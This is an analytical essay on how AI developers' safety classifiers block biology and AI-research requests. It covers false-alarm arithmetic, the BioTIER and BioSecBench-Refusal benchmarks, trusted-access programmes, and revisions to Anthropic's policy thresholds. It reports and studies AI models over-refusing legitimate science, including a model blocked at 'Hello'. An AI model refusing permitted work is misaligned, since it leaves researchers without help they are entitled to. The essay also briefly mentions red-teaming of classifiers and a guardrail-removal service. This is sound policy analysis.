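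The scores were not very stable between runs. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, only eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. GPT-4.1 was fairly consistent about whether a paper involved a pandemic pathogen (0.78), but very inconsistent about whether it revealed ways to make or obtain a dangerous agent (0.33).

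Changing the model made an even bigger difference. Across all the criteria, GPT-4.1 gave the papers from the keyword search an average score of 1.16, while an open model, gpt-oss-120b, gave them 0.19. With the same written definitions, a cut-off of 3 would probably flag far fewer papers using gpt-oss-120b than using GPT-4.1.

Even perfectly consistent verdicts could be wrong, and nobody has yet checked them against expert judgments on a large scale. One flagged paper was about how a bat coronavirus might spread to people, which is ordinary public health research. Abstracts usually give the topic and main results but leave out the detailed methods, where most of the information useful for misuse would be. They also tend to leave out the safety measures. A classifier that reads only abstracts can therefore flag a careful study with an alarming subject and pass a paper whose risky details are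 in the body.

It also assesses finished research, whereas a DURC committee had to predict the results. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* presents its flags as evidence that sensitive information is openly available, not that the papers are dangerous. It suggests that institutions' safety committees could use such tools to decide which projects experts should examine first. This use is sensible because a false positive would take up some of a committee's reading time, while in a chat it leaves the user without an answer.

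### Student or frontier laboratory?

AI research has no equivalent of a named pathogen for a classifier to look for, and a student's training code can look much like a frontier laboratory's. Anthropic's rule relies mainly on topic, which is easy to recognise but does little to distinguish a student's work from a frontier laboratory's. The developer Jonathon Ready, who trained a custom ranking model for a small travel app, argued in June 2026 that ordinary companies now use many techniques that were once confined to AI laboratories. If he is right, topic will become less useful for making this distinction every year.

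**Computing scale** is closer to what worries Anthropic. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation needed to train a language model:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a student's model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Training a laboratory's model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is 100 million times as many. The classifier would not need a precise figure to tell the two apart.

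But many requests contain neither number. A definition based on scale would also miss some of the most valuable work. Laboratories can try new methods on small models before they commit to a large run, so exempting small runs would leave out much of the research that improves large ones.

**The codebase** contains more evidence than a single question. A coding assistant may see settings for thousands of chips, software for managing a private data centre or records of earlier training runs. The records are the most useful because they show what someone has done. Settings can mislead, because a student who downloads a public training framework may get files for large clusters with it. An engineer at a laboratory might show the model only one short file. Companies may also object if a competitor's classifier searches their code for signs of important research.

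**Customer identity** is the best way to tell a student from a laboratory. Dangerous acceleration would require a great many chips and months of work, and few organisations could supply both. Anthropic originally estimated that its restriction would affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations, though it has since withdrawn that estimate. Staff could review a group that small one customer at a time, and each decision would cover all of that customer's requests.

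Definitions based on who is making the request also have weaknesses. A laboratory can buy access through another company, and Anthropic's trouble with nationality checks shows how little it may know about individual users. A laboratory's name doesn't reveal how good its safeguards are or whether a request comes from its safety team. Someone still has to decide which organisations would be dangerous to help.

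The most workable rule would probably combine these criteria. A classifier could flag possible cases by topic, and the developer could then consider who the customer is, what the project files contain and how often the account makes similar requests. Verified students and safety researchers could continue without interruption. An unknown user who asks an isolated question could also get an answer, because one answer about a training pipeline does very little to speed up AI development.

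A developer has to be stricter about biology, where a single successful misuse could be catastrophic. The content of a request has to count for more there, even if the classifier judges content poorly. Yet Anthropic describes no verification programme for AI research, the field where knowing the customer would help most.

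## How many false alarms will researchers accept?

An AI company can truthfully report that its safeguards rarely interfere with anyone, while some of its customers run into them every day. The company and the customers are counting different things:

- The **traffic rate** is the share of all requests to a model that the classifier blocks.
- The **field rate** is the share of harmless requests in one field, such as biology, that it blocks.
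- The **session rate** is the share of one researcher's working sessions that it interrupts at least once.

### How a tiny rate becomes a daily interruption

Suppose a million requests include 10 dangerous ones, and a classifier blocks 95% of the dangerous requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. On average, it blocks 9.5 dangerous requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. That is only about 0.1% of all requests, but because dangerous requests are so rare, about 99% of the blocks are mistakes, even with a very good classifier.

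Those 1,000 mistakes won't fall evenly on everyone. If they all fall on biology, the false-alarm rate in biology is 0.5% (1,000 ÷ 200,000) if the field makes up a fifth of the traffic, and 5% (1,000 ÷ 20,000) if it makes up a fiftieth.

A field rate of 0.5% still sounds low. But a biologist who works with an AI agent may send 200 requests in a session, because the agent makes a new request at each step. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one interruption is:

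1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

False alarms probably cluster in practice. A classifier that reacts to a disease name in the project files might block all 200 requests in one session and none in the next 199 sessions. It would still block 0.5% of requests, but the share of sessions with at least one false alarm would fall from 63% to 0.5%. Most researchers would never notice the classifier, but a researcher whose files contained the disease name could not use the model for that project at all.

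Anthropic's restriction on frontier LLM development could be just as disruptive for a few customers. The company's withdrawn estimate of 0.03% of traffic implied that the safeguard would affect about 30% of requests from the affected organisations, or 3% if they were very heavy users. Even a 3% rate would interrupt nearly every 200-request session if the interventions were independent. Some interventions would be correct, so the false alarm rates would be lower than these figures.

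### What biologists met in 2026

When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of all sessions, although most biology and chemistry requests fell back. If 3% of sessions were about biology and all of them fell back, they would add only 3 percentage points to the overall rate, but a biologist would see a fallback in every biology session.

Scientists complained within days. According to Silicon Canals, a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling was blocked on the first turn, even when the message was only "Hello". Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, so files or saved instructions about disease may have triggered the block. The outlet also found Fable 5's marketing as a model for science hard to reconcile with its inability to explain a prion, a misfolded protein that causes disease, without falling back. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder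 who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quoted the founder of Abliteration.ai, a service that removes models' guardrails. The founder thought Anthropic was betting that people trusted its brand enough to "just deal with" refusals. The founder sells an alternative and so has an interest in that bet failing, but this is a fair description of the choice Anthropic faced.

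The frustration began before Fable 5. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a bioengineering group, said of using the leading models in May 2026, "my daily experience is one of frustration". LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes him to introduce BioSecBench-Refusal, which his group helped build. He therefore had a professional interest in the problem, which may also explain why he encountered it daily.

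Complaints show that a problem exists, but they are a poor measure of its size. Scientists who had no trouble had little reason to post about it, and some who did have trouble may have gone back to an older model without posting about it.

How much a false alarm sets a researcher back also depends on what they get instead. A biologist whose request triggered one still got an answer from Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best generally available model a day earlier. Anthropic argued that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. Biologists lost little compared with that delay, and they gained a better model for their programming and writing. But they were much worse off than physicists, who could use Fable 5 for their main work.

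When Anthropic narrowed the block in August, patients and students benefited most. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, and the company acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic means the rule to cover such work, so a more accurate classifier would do little for a virologist, who needs a narrower rule or an exemption.

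### Why BioTIER looks so much milder

The BioTIER benchmark, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gives a more reassuring picture. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. They sorted the prompts into three tiers according to who should get an answer:

| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
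| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the most dangerous topics | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical DURC | 149 | Detailed dual-use research | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and general questions that touch on risky subjects | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues sent each prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers. The models received a single message and had no tools. If a provider's filter didn't stop the request, three other AI models judged whether the answer contained what the user had asked for. A partial answer, or one full of warnings, still counted as an answer.

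Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the Related Biology prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score at 76.3%, though SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives that score as 75%. SecureBio calls refusing legitimate science a "minority failure mode". Results were similar for Beam, a newer model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says it responded as expected to 97.2% of the harmless prompts, compared with 97.7% to 100% for the models it was compared with.

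These results seem hard to reconcile with BioSecBench-Refusal, in which the tested configurations refused 7% to 74% of legitimate tasks. Several differences between the benchmarks explain much of the gap.

The most important difference between the benchmarks is what they count as a mistake. BioTIER treats refusing a dual-use question as correct, because it scores models as if an unverified member of the public were asking. If a model refused every Biomedical DURC prompt and answered every Related Biology prompt, BioTIER would record no false alarms. But a qualified virologist, who should be able to ask about both tiers, would lose 149 of 293 answers, or 51%. BioSecBench-Refusal counts refusing professional work against a model, because it adapted its routine tasks from published research.

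The Related Biology prompts are also generally shorter and more conceptual than the rest of BioTIER, while the agentic tasks involve data files and many steps. A filter with a 1% chance of stopping the work at each step would stop only 1% of single questions but about a third of 40-step tasks (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%).

The results also depend on which models were tested. BioTIER's 52 models include many old, small or openly downloadable ones with few safeguards, which raise the typical result towards 100%. Half of the configurations in the agentic study used Claude models, which were among the strictest in both benchmarks. A model with Fable 5's launch safeguards would presumably have scored far below all 52 BioTIER models.

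BioTIER is still useful for seeing what strictness costs. These four results cover most of the range:

| Model | Refused, of the 398 prompts in the two restricted tiers | Answered, of the 144 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, July 2026 | 73.5% | Close to 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | Close to 100% |

Gemini's result is the most encouraging. Its refusal rate in the restricted tiers rose from 45.5% in May to 73.5% in July, apparently because Google added a filter, and it still answered almost all the harmless prompts. A developer that starts with weak safeguards can evidently improve them a lot before honest users are refused much more often.

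After that, each extra threat stopped seems to come with more false alarms. Sonnet 4.6 refused about 23 percentage points more of both the restricted and the harmless prompts than Gemini did. Harmless questions vastly outnumber dangerous ones in real use, so a trade that looks even on the benchmark could mean thousands of extra false alarms for each extra threat stopped.

That comparison overstates how much false alarms would affect an ordinary student, because ten of the 24 harmless themes are deliberately close to the boundary. They include general questions about virology, biosafety and the history or nature of biological weapons. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 made most of their mistakes on these themes. A student of plant anatomy would rarely encounter a false alarm, but someone teaching a biosecurity course might find a quarter or more of the syllabus blocked.

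### Does anyone know what researchers will tolerate?

Neither benchmark measures how many false alarms researchers will accept. Both count refusals but don't record what the user does next. Marshall and colleagues leave for future work the question of how much false alarms hinder scientists in practice.

A developer such as Anthropic could study this directly by randomly varying the width of its safety margin between customers and recording who rephrases the question, accepts the fallback, gives up or cancels. The experiment would carry some risk, but a small trial would teach the company much more than another month of customer complaints would.

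The number of false alarms researchers accept would surely depend on how useful the model is to them. Suppose Fable 5 saves a biologist an hour per session compared with the next best model, and each refusal wastes ten minutes. The biologist breaks even at six refusals, or 3% of a 200-request session. If the model instead offers a fallback that wastes only two minutes, the break-even point is 30 interruptions, or 15%. A developer can therefore make the same error rate much easier to tolerate by improving what happens after a block.

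#### Leaving for another model

Researchers who are fed up with false alarms and can accept a slightly weaker model can avoid them by switching to an openly downloadable one. SecureBio estimates that these models are only about four months behind closed ones, and one of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered about 95% of the prompts in BioTIER's restricted tiers at least most of the time.

These figures show how easy it is to leave, but not how many people have left. Counting cancellations wouldn't reliably show that either, because a laboratory might keep Claude for programming and use something else for virology. LatchBio plausibly argues that refusals disrupt legitimate work and reduce trust in AI tools, but its benchmark didn't measure trust.

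Malicious users can also switch to another model, which weakens the case for tolerating false alarms. A strict developer can reply that other models lack the dangerous ability its own model has.

#### What developers aim for

Companies' own targets suggest what they think customers will bear. Anthropic's 2026 production classifier, for example, refused only 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic.

Fable 5's figure of nearly 5% is a share of sessions, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier classifier's 0.05%, which is a share of requests. If a typical session had 20 requests and the errors were independent, a 0.05% rate per request would affect about 1% of sessions. The increase would then be about fivefold rather than a hundredfold, and part of it would come from cybersecurity, which the earlier classifier didn't cover.

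Anthropic accepted that increase because it thought the model was more dangerous, and it told users from the start that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* similarly acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Neither statement commits the company to a maximum field rate of false alarms, which a biologist would need to know before building a project around the model.

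#### Lessons from DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA face a similar problem when they screen orders for dangerous sequences. A harmless order can resemble part of a pathogen's genome, so staff usually review flagged orders and may ask the customer about the project. If 1% of 10,000 orders each needed an hour of review, staff would spend 100 hours on them.

When a DNA company's screening wrongly flags an order, the customer waits but normally still gets the DNA. The company covers most of the expense of these false alarms, which gives it a reason to improve the screening. When a chatbot's classifier wrongly flags a chat, the user gets a worse answer and the developer may hardly notice. Human review of every flagged chat would be too slow and intrusive, but a developer could offer it to researchers whose projects keep triggering the classifier.

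#### What would be worth tolerating?

The public might reasonably want more false alarms than researchers would choose. In the example of a million requests, suppose each of the 1,000 false alarms costs a user $10 worth of time. That comes to $10,000, or about $1,050 for each dangerous request stopped. If one in a million dangerous requests would otherwise lead to a disaster costing $1 trillion, stopping one is worth $1 million on average.

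The conclusion holds even if these invented numbers change a lot, so the calculation supports fairly broad blocking in biology. But it makes blocking look better than it is, because it leaves out treatments that arrive late when biologists have worse tools, and it assumes that a block prevents the harm rather than sending the person to another model.

For AI research, unlike biology, the harm prevented by withholding an answer usually doesn't justify the false alarms. One answer about a training pipeline contributes very little to any disaster, so even $1,050 may be too much to pay to withhold it. A classifier for AI research should therefore have a much lower false positive rate than one for biology.

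### How trusted access moves the burden

With trusted access, scientists apply once, and after approval they face fewer interruptions. The programmes differ in what they offer:

| Programme | Who qualifies | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals, through vetted organisations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology |
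| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations whose research purpose fits their mission | OpenAI's mainline models for approved biology work |
| OpenAI's access to GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations with strong oversight and security | A specialised model for life-science research |

Anthropic's programme grew slowly. When Fable 5 launched, the company planned to admit a small number of researchers within weeks. In late August, *Expanding our support for scientists* announced that the company had enrolled the first participants in a scheme developed with the US government. By November, vetted organisations could get the latest model through the verification programmes, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

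The August announcement also offered 10,000 free or discounted places on a Claude plan for scientists. To qualify, an applicant had to lead a research group at an academic or nonprofit institution. Biologists and chemists who qualified were still limited to Opus models for their professional work, because Anthropic did not accept an academic post as proof that someone could safely use its strongest model for biology.

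OpenAI has published more detailed conditions in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. OpenAI also asks about channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider misuse, and a named person in charge of monitoring. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. They must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the terms, unless they are government bodies legally barred from agreeing to this.

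OpenAI at first offered GPT-Rosalind only to business customers in the United States. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

A drug company with lawyers and a security department can easily meet these conditions, but a small university will find it harder. Some institutions have only one biosafety practitioner or none. Independent scientists, and students whose universities haven't joined, have no organisation to apply through.

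The time needed to apply also favours large groups. Suppose an application takes 40 hours of staff time, and each researcher is interrupted once a day and loses 15 minutes each time. Approval would have to prevent 160 interruptions to save as much time as the application took. A laboratory with 20 researchers would reach that point in eight working days, while a researcher working alone would need 160, or about eight months.

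Verification solves only part of the safety problem. Marshall and colleagues warn that users may share or fake their credentials, that institutions supervise research to different standards, and that proof of identity doesn't reveal intent. They recommend keeping the most dangerous tier closed even to most verified scientists, which would limit the damage a dishonest user could do.

Well-connected scientists are also the users most able to explain why a block is mistaken, and the most likely to get attention when they complain. Once they have their own access, the developer will hear fewer complaints about the public classifier, even if it blocks students and independent researchers as often as before. A developer could guard against this by publishing the field rate separately for people inside and outside the programme.

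### What would verification look like for AI researchers?

Cybersecurity is a better model for AI research than biology is, because cybersecurity and AI research are both done on computers, without oversight from a biosafety committee. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, and security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work.

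A similar scheme for AI research could ask for more evidence as the possible contribution to frontier development grows:

| Applicant | Evidence | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Student or academic training small models | University affiliation and a rough limit on computing power | Ordinary training code and mathematics |
| Interpretability or safety researcher | A project description and a supervisor or funder who can vouch for it | Experiments on large models, including new pretraining methods |
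| Company training large models | Its safeguards, computing resources and plans for release | Decided case by case |

Anthropic could verify students with the same light check it already uses to verify academics for its subsidised plan, and lift the restriction on frontier LLM development for students who pass. Some applicants would lie, but a few dishonest students would barely speed up AI progress. Usage limits would catch a laboratory that tried to do large-scale work through student accounts.

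Safety researchers need looser restrictions, since useful experiments can require the same pipelines and large clusters as a commercial model. Many would also struggle if only organisations could qualify, because an independent researcher may have a grant but no employer. A funder could confirm the project instead. In return, the researcher might agree to keep records of large training runs for Anthropic or an outside auditor to inspect.

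Companies are the hardest applicants to judge fairly. To show that their safeguards are adequate, they might have to reveal unpublished research to Anthropic, a competitor that could then refuse them for commercial reasons. An independent reviewer could examine the evidence and tell Anthropic only whether the applicant met the standard. Someone would first have to write that standard and decide how careful a rival must be before it is safe to help.

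## Who revises the boundary, and how?

Whoever writes a standard for safe research help will soon have to change it, because models improve, scientists discover new risks and rules turn out to block the wrong people. The US government, company boards and the staff who maintain classifiers each revise their own boundaries. They differ greatly in how quickly they make changes and how much outsiders can see.

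### Three timetables

| | US policy on dangerous biology | Anthropic's safety framework | Fable 5's biology classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Review at least every four years | Five versions from February to July 2026 | About two months from launch to revision |
| Who decides | OSTP, the White House science office | The board, on a proposal from two executives | Anthropic |
| Who must be consulted | Federal agencies | The company's oversight trust | Nobody, under the published framework |
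| What is published | The policy, and an annual report from the review body | The full text and a log of changes | An announcement |
| What prompts a change | New science and problems in applying the policy | Unclear wording, new models and tests that no longer work | False positives and successful attacks |

The government has been the slowest. President Trump's May 2025 order gave OSTP until September 2 of that year to issue a new policy on dangerous gain-of-function research. OSTP issued it on July 20, 2026, ten and a half months late.

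*The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) quotes Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who reviewed drafts of the policy as a contractor for NIH. Nickels saw no practical reason for the delay. He said officials were arguing over how much the public would see and whether parts of the government could bypass the rules on national security grounds. The final policy gives national security work a faster review, and the review body's annual public report will leave out sensitive details.

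In the meantime, NIH staff had to decide which projects fell under the order's temporary suspension. Almost none of the 40 they paused involved virology. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has long opposed gain-of-function research, accused the staff responsible for virology of nullifying the order by not reporting their projects. NIH said it strongly supported the order. If Ebright is right, the government's new definition had little effect on what it funded.

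OSTP could revise the U.S. government policy at any time or wait until July 2030. The policy requires the review to consider new risks from emerging science and any difficulties in applying the rules. Funding agencies must also report every year to three senior White House officials, and they can recommend better ways to assess risk. The policy names only federal agencies for OSTP to consult, whereas OSTP collected public comments before its 2014 policy.

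Anthropic has revised its framework much more often. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the oversight trust. The officer also approves decisions to release models and settles questions of interpretation, so the same person helps decide both how to word a threshold and whether a model has crossed it.

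Anthropic must publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect. In the 2024 version, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect. Publishing on the same day gives outsiders no time to object beforehand.

Frequent revision can be useful. Readers of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy noticed that "progress" in the AI research threshold had two possible meanings, and Anthropic corrected the wording 37 days after that version took effect. But a company can change its basic commitments just as quickly. GovAI notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone.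 Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead.

### Rewriting the biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 with almost all biology blocked, and it announced a narrower classifier 59 days later. According to Anthropic, its staff took four steps to revise the classifier:

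1. They rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt benign uses in detail.
2. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes.
3. They produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier.
4. They checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research while allowing more benign requests.

Starting with a broad rule and narrowing it is safer than doing the reverse. While the rule is too broad, most of its mistakes send harmless questions to a weaker model, and the people who asked them complain. A company that started with a narrow rule might discover the rule's mistakes only after someone had misused the model.

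The revision reduced the number of probably harmless requests blocked as a safety margin. Dual-use work in virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic's view of which biology is dangerous did not change.

The 85% drop in biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests is good evidence that the classifier now interrupts fewer people, but almost no evidence about safety. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 biology requests are dangerous. The launch classifier blocks 9,000 requests, including all 10 dangerous ones, and the new classifier blocks 1,350, an 85% drop. If the new classifier missed five dangerous requests but was otherwise identical, it would block 1,345, and the drop would still round to 85%.

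Anthropic's announcement omits the missed-case rate for each classifier, the share of the remaining blocks that are mistakes, the new constitution, and the experts' names and comments. Some secrecy is sensible, since a list of missed topics would show attackers where to look. But Anthropic could measure one overall missed-case rate on a private set of dangerous requests, before and after each revision, and publish it without revealing much. Outsiders could then start to check the promise in the company's framework to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers.

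Anthropic already collects related evidence. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, describes an automated system that searches for weaknesses in the company's biological weapons classifiers (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic compared the system with outside testers paid for finding weaknesses, on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human testing took weeks to months.

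A tool this fast could test every revised classifier before customers use it. The published results compare two ways of finding weaknesses, but they don't show whether each generation of classifier was harder to defeat than the one before.

### A threshold changes before a release

Version 3.3 of Anthropic's framework took effect on May 26, two weeks before the company released Mythos 5 and judged it against the new wording. The revision rewrote CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons:

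| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help threat actors | Replace the scarce experts who are now the main barrier |
| Example of a team | Moderately resourced, with expert support | Well resourced, with recent PhDs |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The new description of the model's ability makes the threshold harder to cross, and the lower level of harm makes it easier.

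Anthropic said the change brought the threshold closer to the threat it was worried about. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, quoted in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic called the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold" and said its reasons for clearing earlier models would still hold. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, points out that Anthropic made this judgment alone and that outside reviewers or regulators might disagree.

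Mythos 5 was a much closer case than those earlier models. Anthropic concluded that it was near the version 3.3 threshold but fell short of it. The company thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. That sounds a lot like the significant help to threat actors described in the old wording.

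The model's main weaknesses were a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgment. These are good reasons to doubt that it could replace a world-leading specialist, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could significantly help a team. Mythos 5 might still have fallen short of the old threshold, which also required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

The verdict made little difference to Fable 5's users, since Anthropic added broader biology classifiers anyway. It mattered more for security, because Anthropic's recommendations for the industry call for a strong argument, once a model crosses CB-2, that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by stealing it. Anthropic would have struggled to make that argument for Mythos 5, since it acknowledged that a determined attempt by a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's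 biological abilities without safeguards.

Anthropic applied the revised threshold again in September and found, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 did not meet it either. The Frontier Safety Roadmap still had the old wording after an October update, so the company's public documents contained two definitions of the same danger.

### Correction or convenience?

The timing of the change supports the suspicion that developers move thresholds as their models approach them. Other changes had similar timing. Anthropic dropped its entry-level AI research threshold two weeks after reporting that it was hard to rule out. In 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy allowed six months. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. That may well be true, but the longer interval was also convenient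 for a company that had missed its deadline.

Some evidence also suggests that the CB-2 revision was a real clarification. hugobowne's *CB Threat Models* includes notes on Anthropic's April assessment of Mythos Preview that use the old wording but already describe it as requiring a model to work like a world-leading expert or a top research team. If most readers understood it that way, the revision changed the text more than the meaning. A company that only wanted an easier test would also have had little reason to lower the required harm.

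Outsiders could learn a lot about the change in wording if Anthropic judged its next model under both versions and published both verdicts. If the verdicts matched, the change would have made no difference to that model. If they differed, Anthropic would have to defend the new wording for an actual model. Its assurance about earlier models is much less informative, because those models were further from the threshold, and outsiders can't settle the question by guessing at the company's motives.

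A waiting period would help too. If changes took effect after 90 days, version 3.3 would have applied from August 24, so Anthropic would have judged Mythos 5 under the old wording and Mythos 5.1 under the new. The drawback is that a company would have to keep a faulty definition for three months, although it could add safeguards in the meantime.

An independent reviewer could also examine the reasons for a change before the board votes. Since April, Anthropic's oversight trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. The framework gives the trust no similar power over changes to the thresholds.

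Over many revisions, honest corrections should make some thresholds easier to cross and others harder. Anthropic's revisions so far have gone in both directions. In April 2026 it added a second way to cross the AI research threshold, and in July it made the first way harder.

### Changes that outsiders found

Developers can also change a safeguard without changing any published threshold. When Marshall and colleagues repeated their BioTIER tests on four models in July 2026, only weeks after the first run, three of the models behaved very differently:

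| Model | Restricted prompts refused in May | Refused on July 2 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −14.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | +0.1 |

The model names stayed the same, so customers had no obvious reason to expect a change. News outlets covered Google's update to its mental health safeguards during this period, but SecureBio found the biology changes through its own tests.

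On average, GPT-5.5 answered about 59 more of the 398 restricted prompts in July than in May (14.9 percentage points). The tests can't show whether OpenAI meant to relax the safeguard or something had gone wrong. A deliberate change might have helped professional biologists, since some of the restricted prompts are dual-use questions. The change did little for ordinary users, because GPT-5.5 already answered almost all the harmless prompts.

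Outside monitoring matters because a developer may not notice that its model has started answering more dangerous questions. Even if it does notice, it has much less reason to announce this than to tell customers that the model has become less frustrating.

SecureBio now runs a public tracker of refusals and plans to update it as new models come out. It should also retest existing models on a regular schedule, because the large changes in July did not come from new releases. Developers can request access to the prompts, so a company could improve its score by training its classifier on them. The tracker would be more reliable if SecureBio kept some of the prompts secret.

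### Taking the decision outside companies

Industry employees have made some of the strongest calls for outside control of AI research. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes their warning of "a real risk" that AI abilities will grow faster than people can understand or control them. According to Fortune (2026), the letter states that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the frontier. The employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

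An early copy of the open letter in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* had 1,224 signatures. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the letter's request and stresses that it concerns future mechanisms, not a slowdown now. The total had passed 1,300 by August 4, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). So many signatures show that concern is widespread among people who know the work, but not how likely the danger is. The letter also leaves open who would decide when to slow down.

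The Institute for Progress, a policy research organisation, examined the letter's argument and called "pacing" a vague term. It found good evidence that AI is taking over more AI research, but far less evidence about how much this will speed up progress. Anthropic's index jumped with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August.

The Institute proposes a conditional rule:

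1. Analysts specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and set thresholds for them.
2. If a company exceeds a threshold, the government gives it incentives to move chips and staff to other work.
3. The company uses those resources to spread existing AI more widely, or to make further automated research safer.

This rule would still let AI improve much faster than it does today. The Institute wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, with a budget of at least $84 million a year. It also wants the government and industry to develop ways to verify how data centres use their chips. Without verification, a regulator would have to trust each company's account of its own research. The proposal offers a way to reach a definition, but the Institute leaves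 the thresholds for later analysis.

Anthropic also accepts that companies shouldn't make these decisions alone. It writes in its framework that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. By December 15, 2026, the company plans to publish a proposal on independent evaluators working inside AI companies. By January 15, 2027, it intends to propose ways for governments to target the pace of AI development, or explain why it decided not to.

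*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals from members of Congress, none of them yet law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

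These powers apply to whole models, so they would mainly shift decisions about capability thresholds to the regulator. Companies would still write most of their own blocking rules, unless the regulator made approval depend on those rules.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures might also arrive late, because they would take 18 months to start, which means mid-2028 at the earliest. In its roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The White House has set frontier developers a shorter deadline, December 31, for hiring external safety auditors.

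### The case against a single definition

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on one blueprint for regulating frontier AI, argues that a requirement for government assessment is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. CAISI would need enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The blueprint relies on private assessors, but the Institute suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories.

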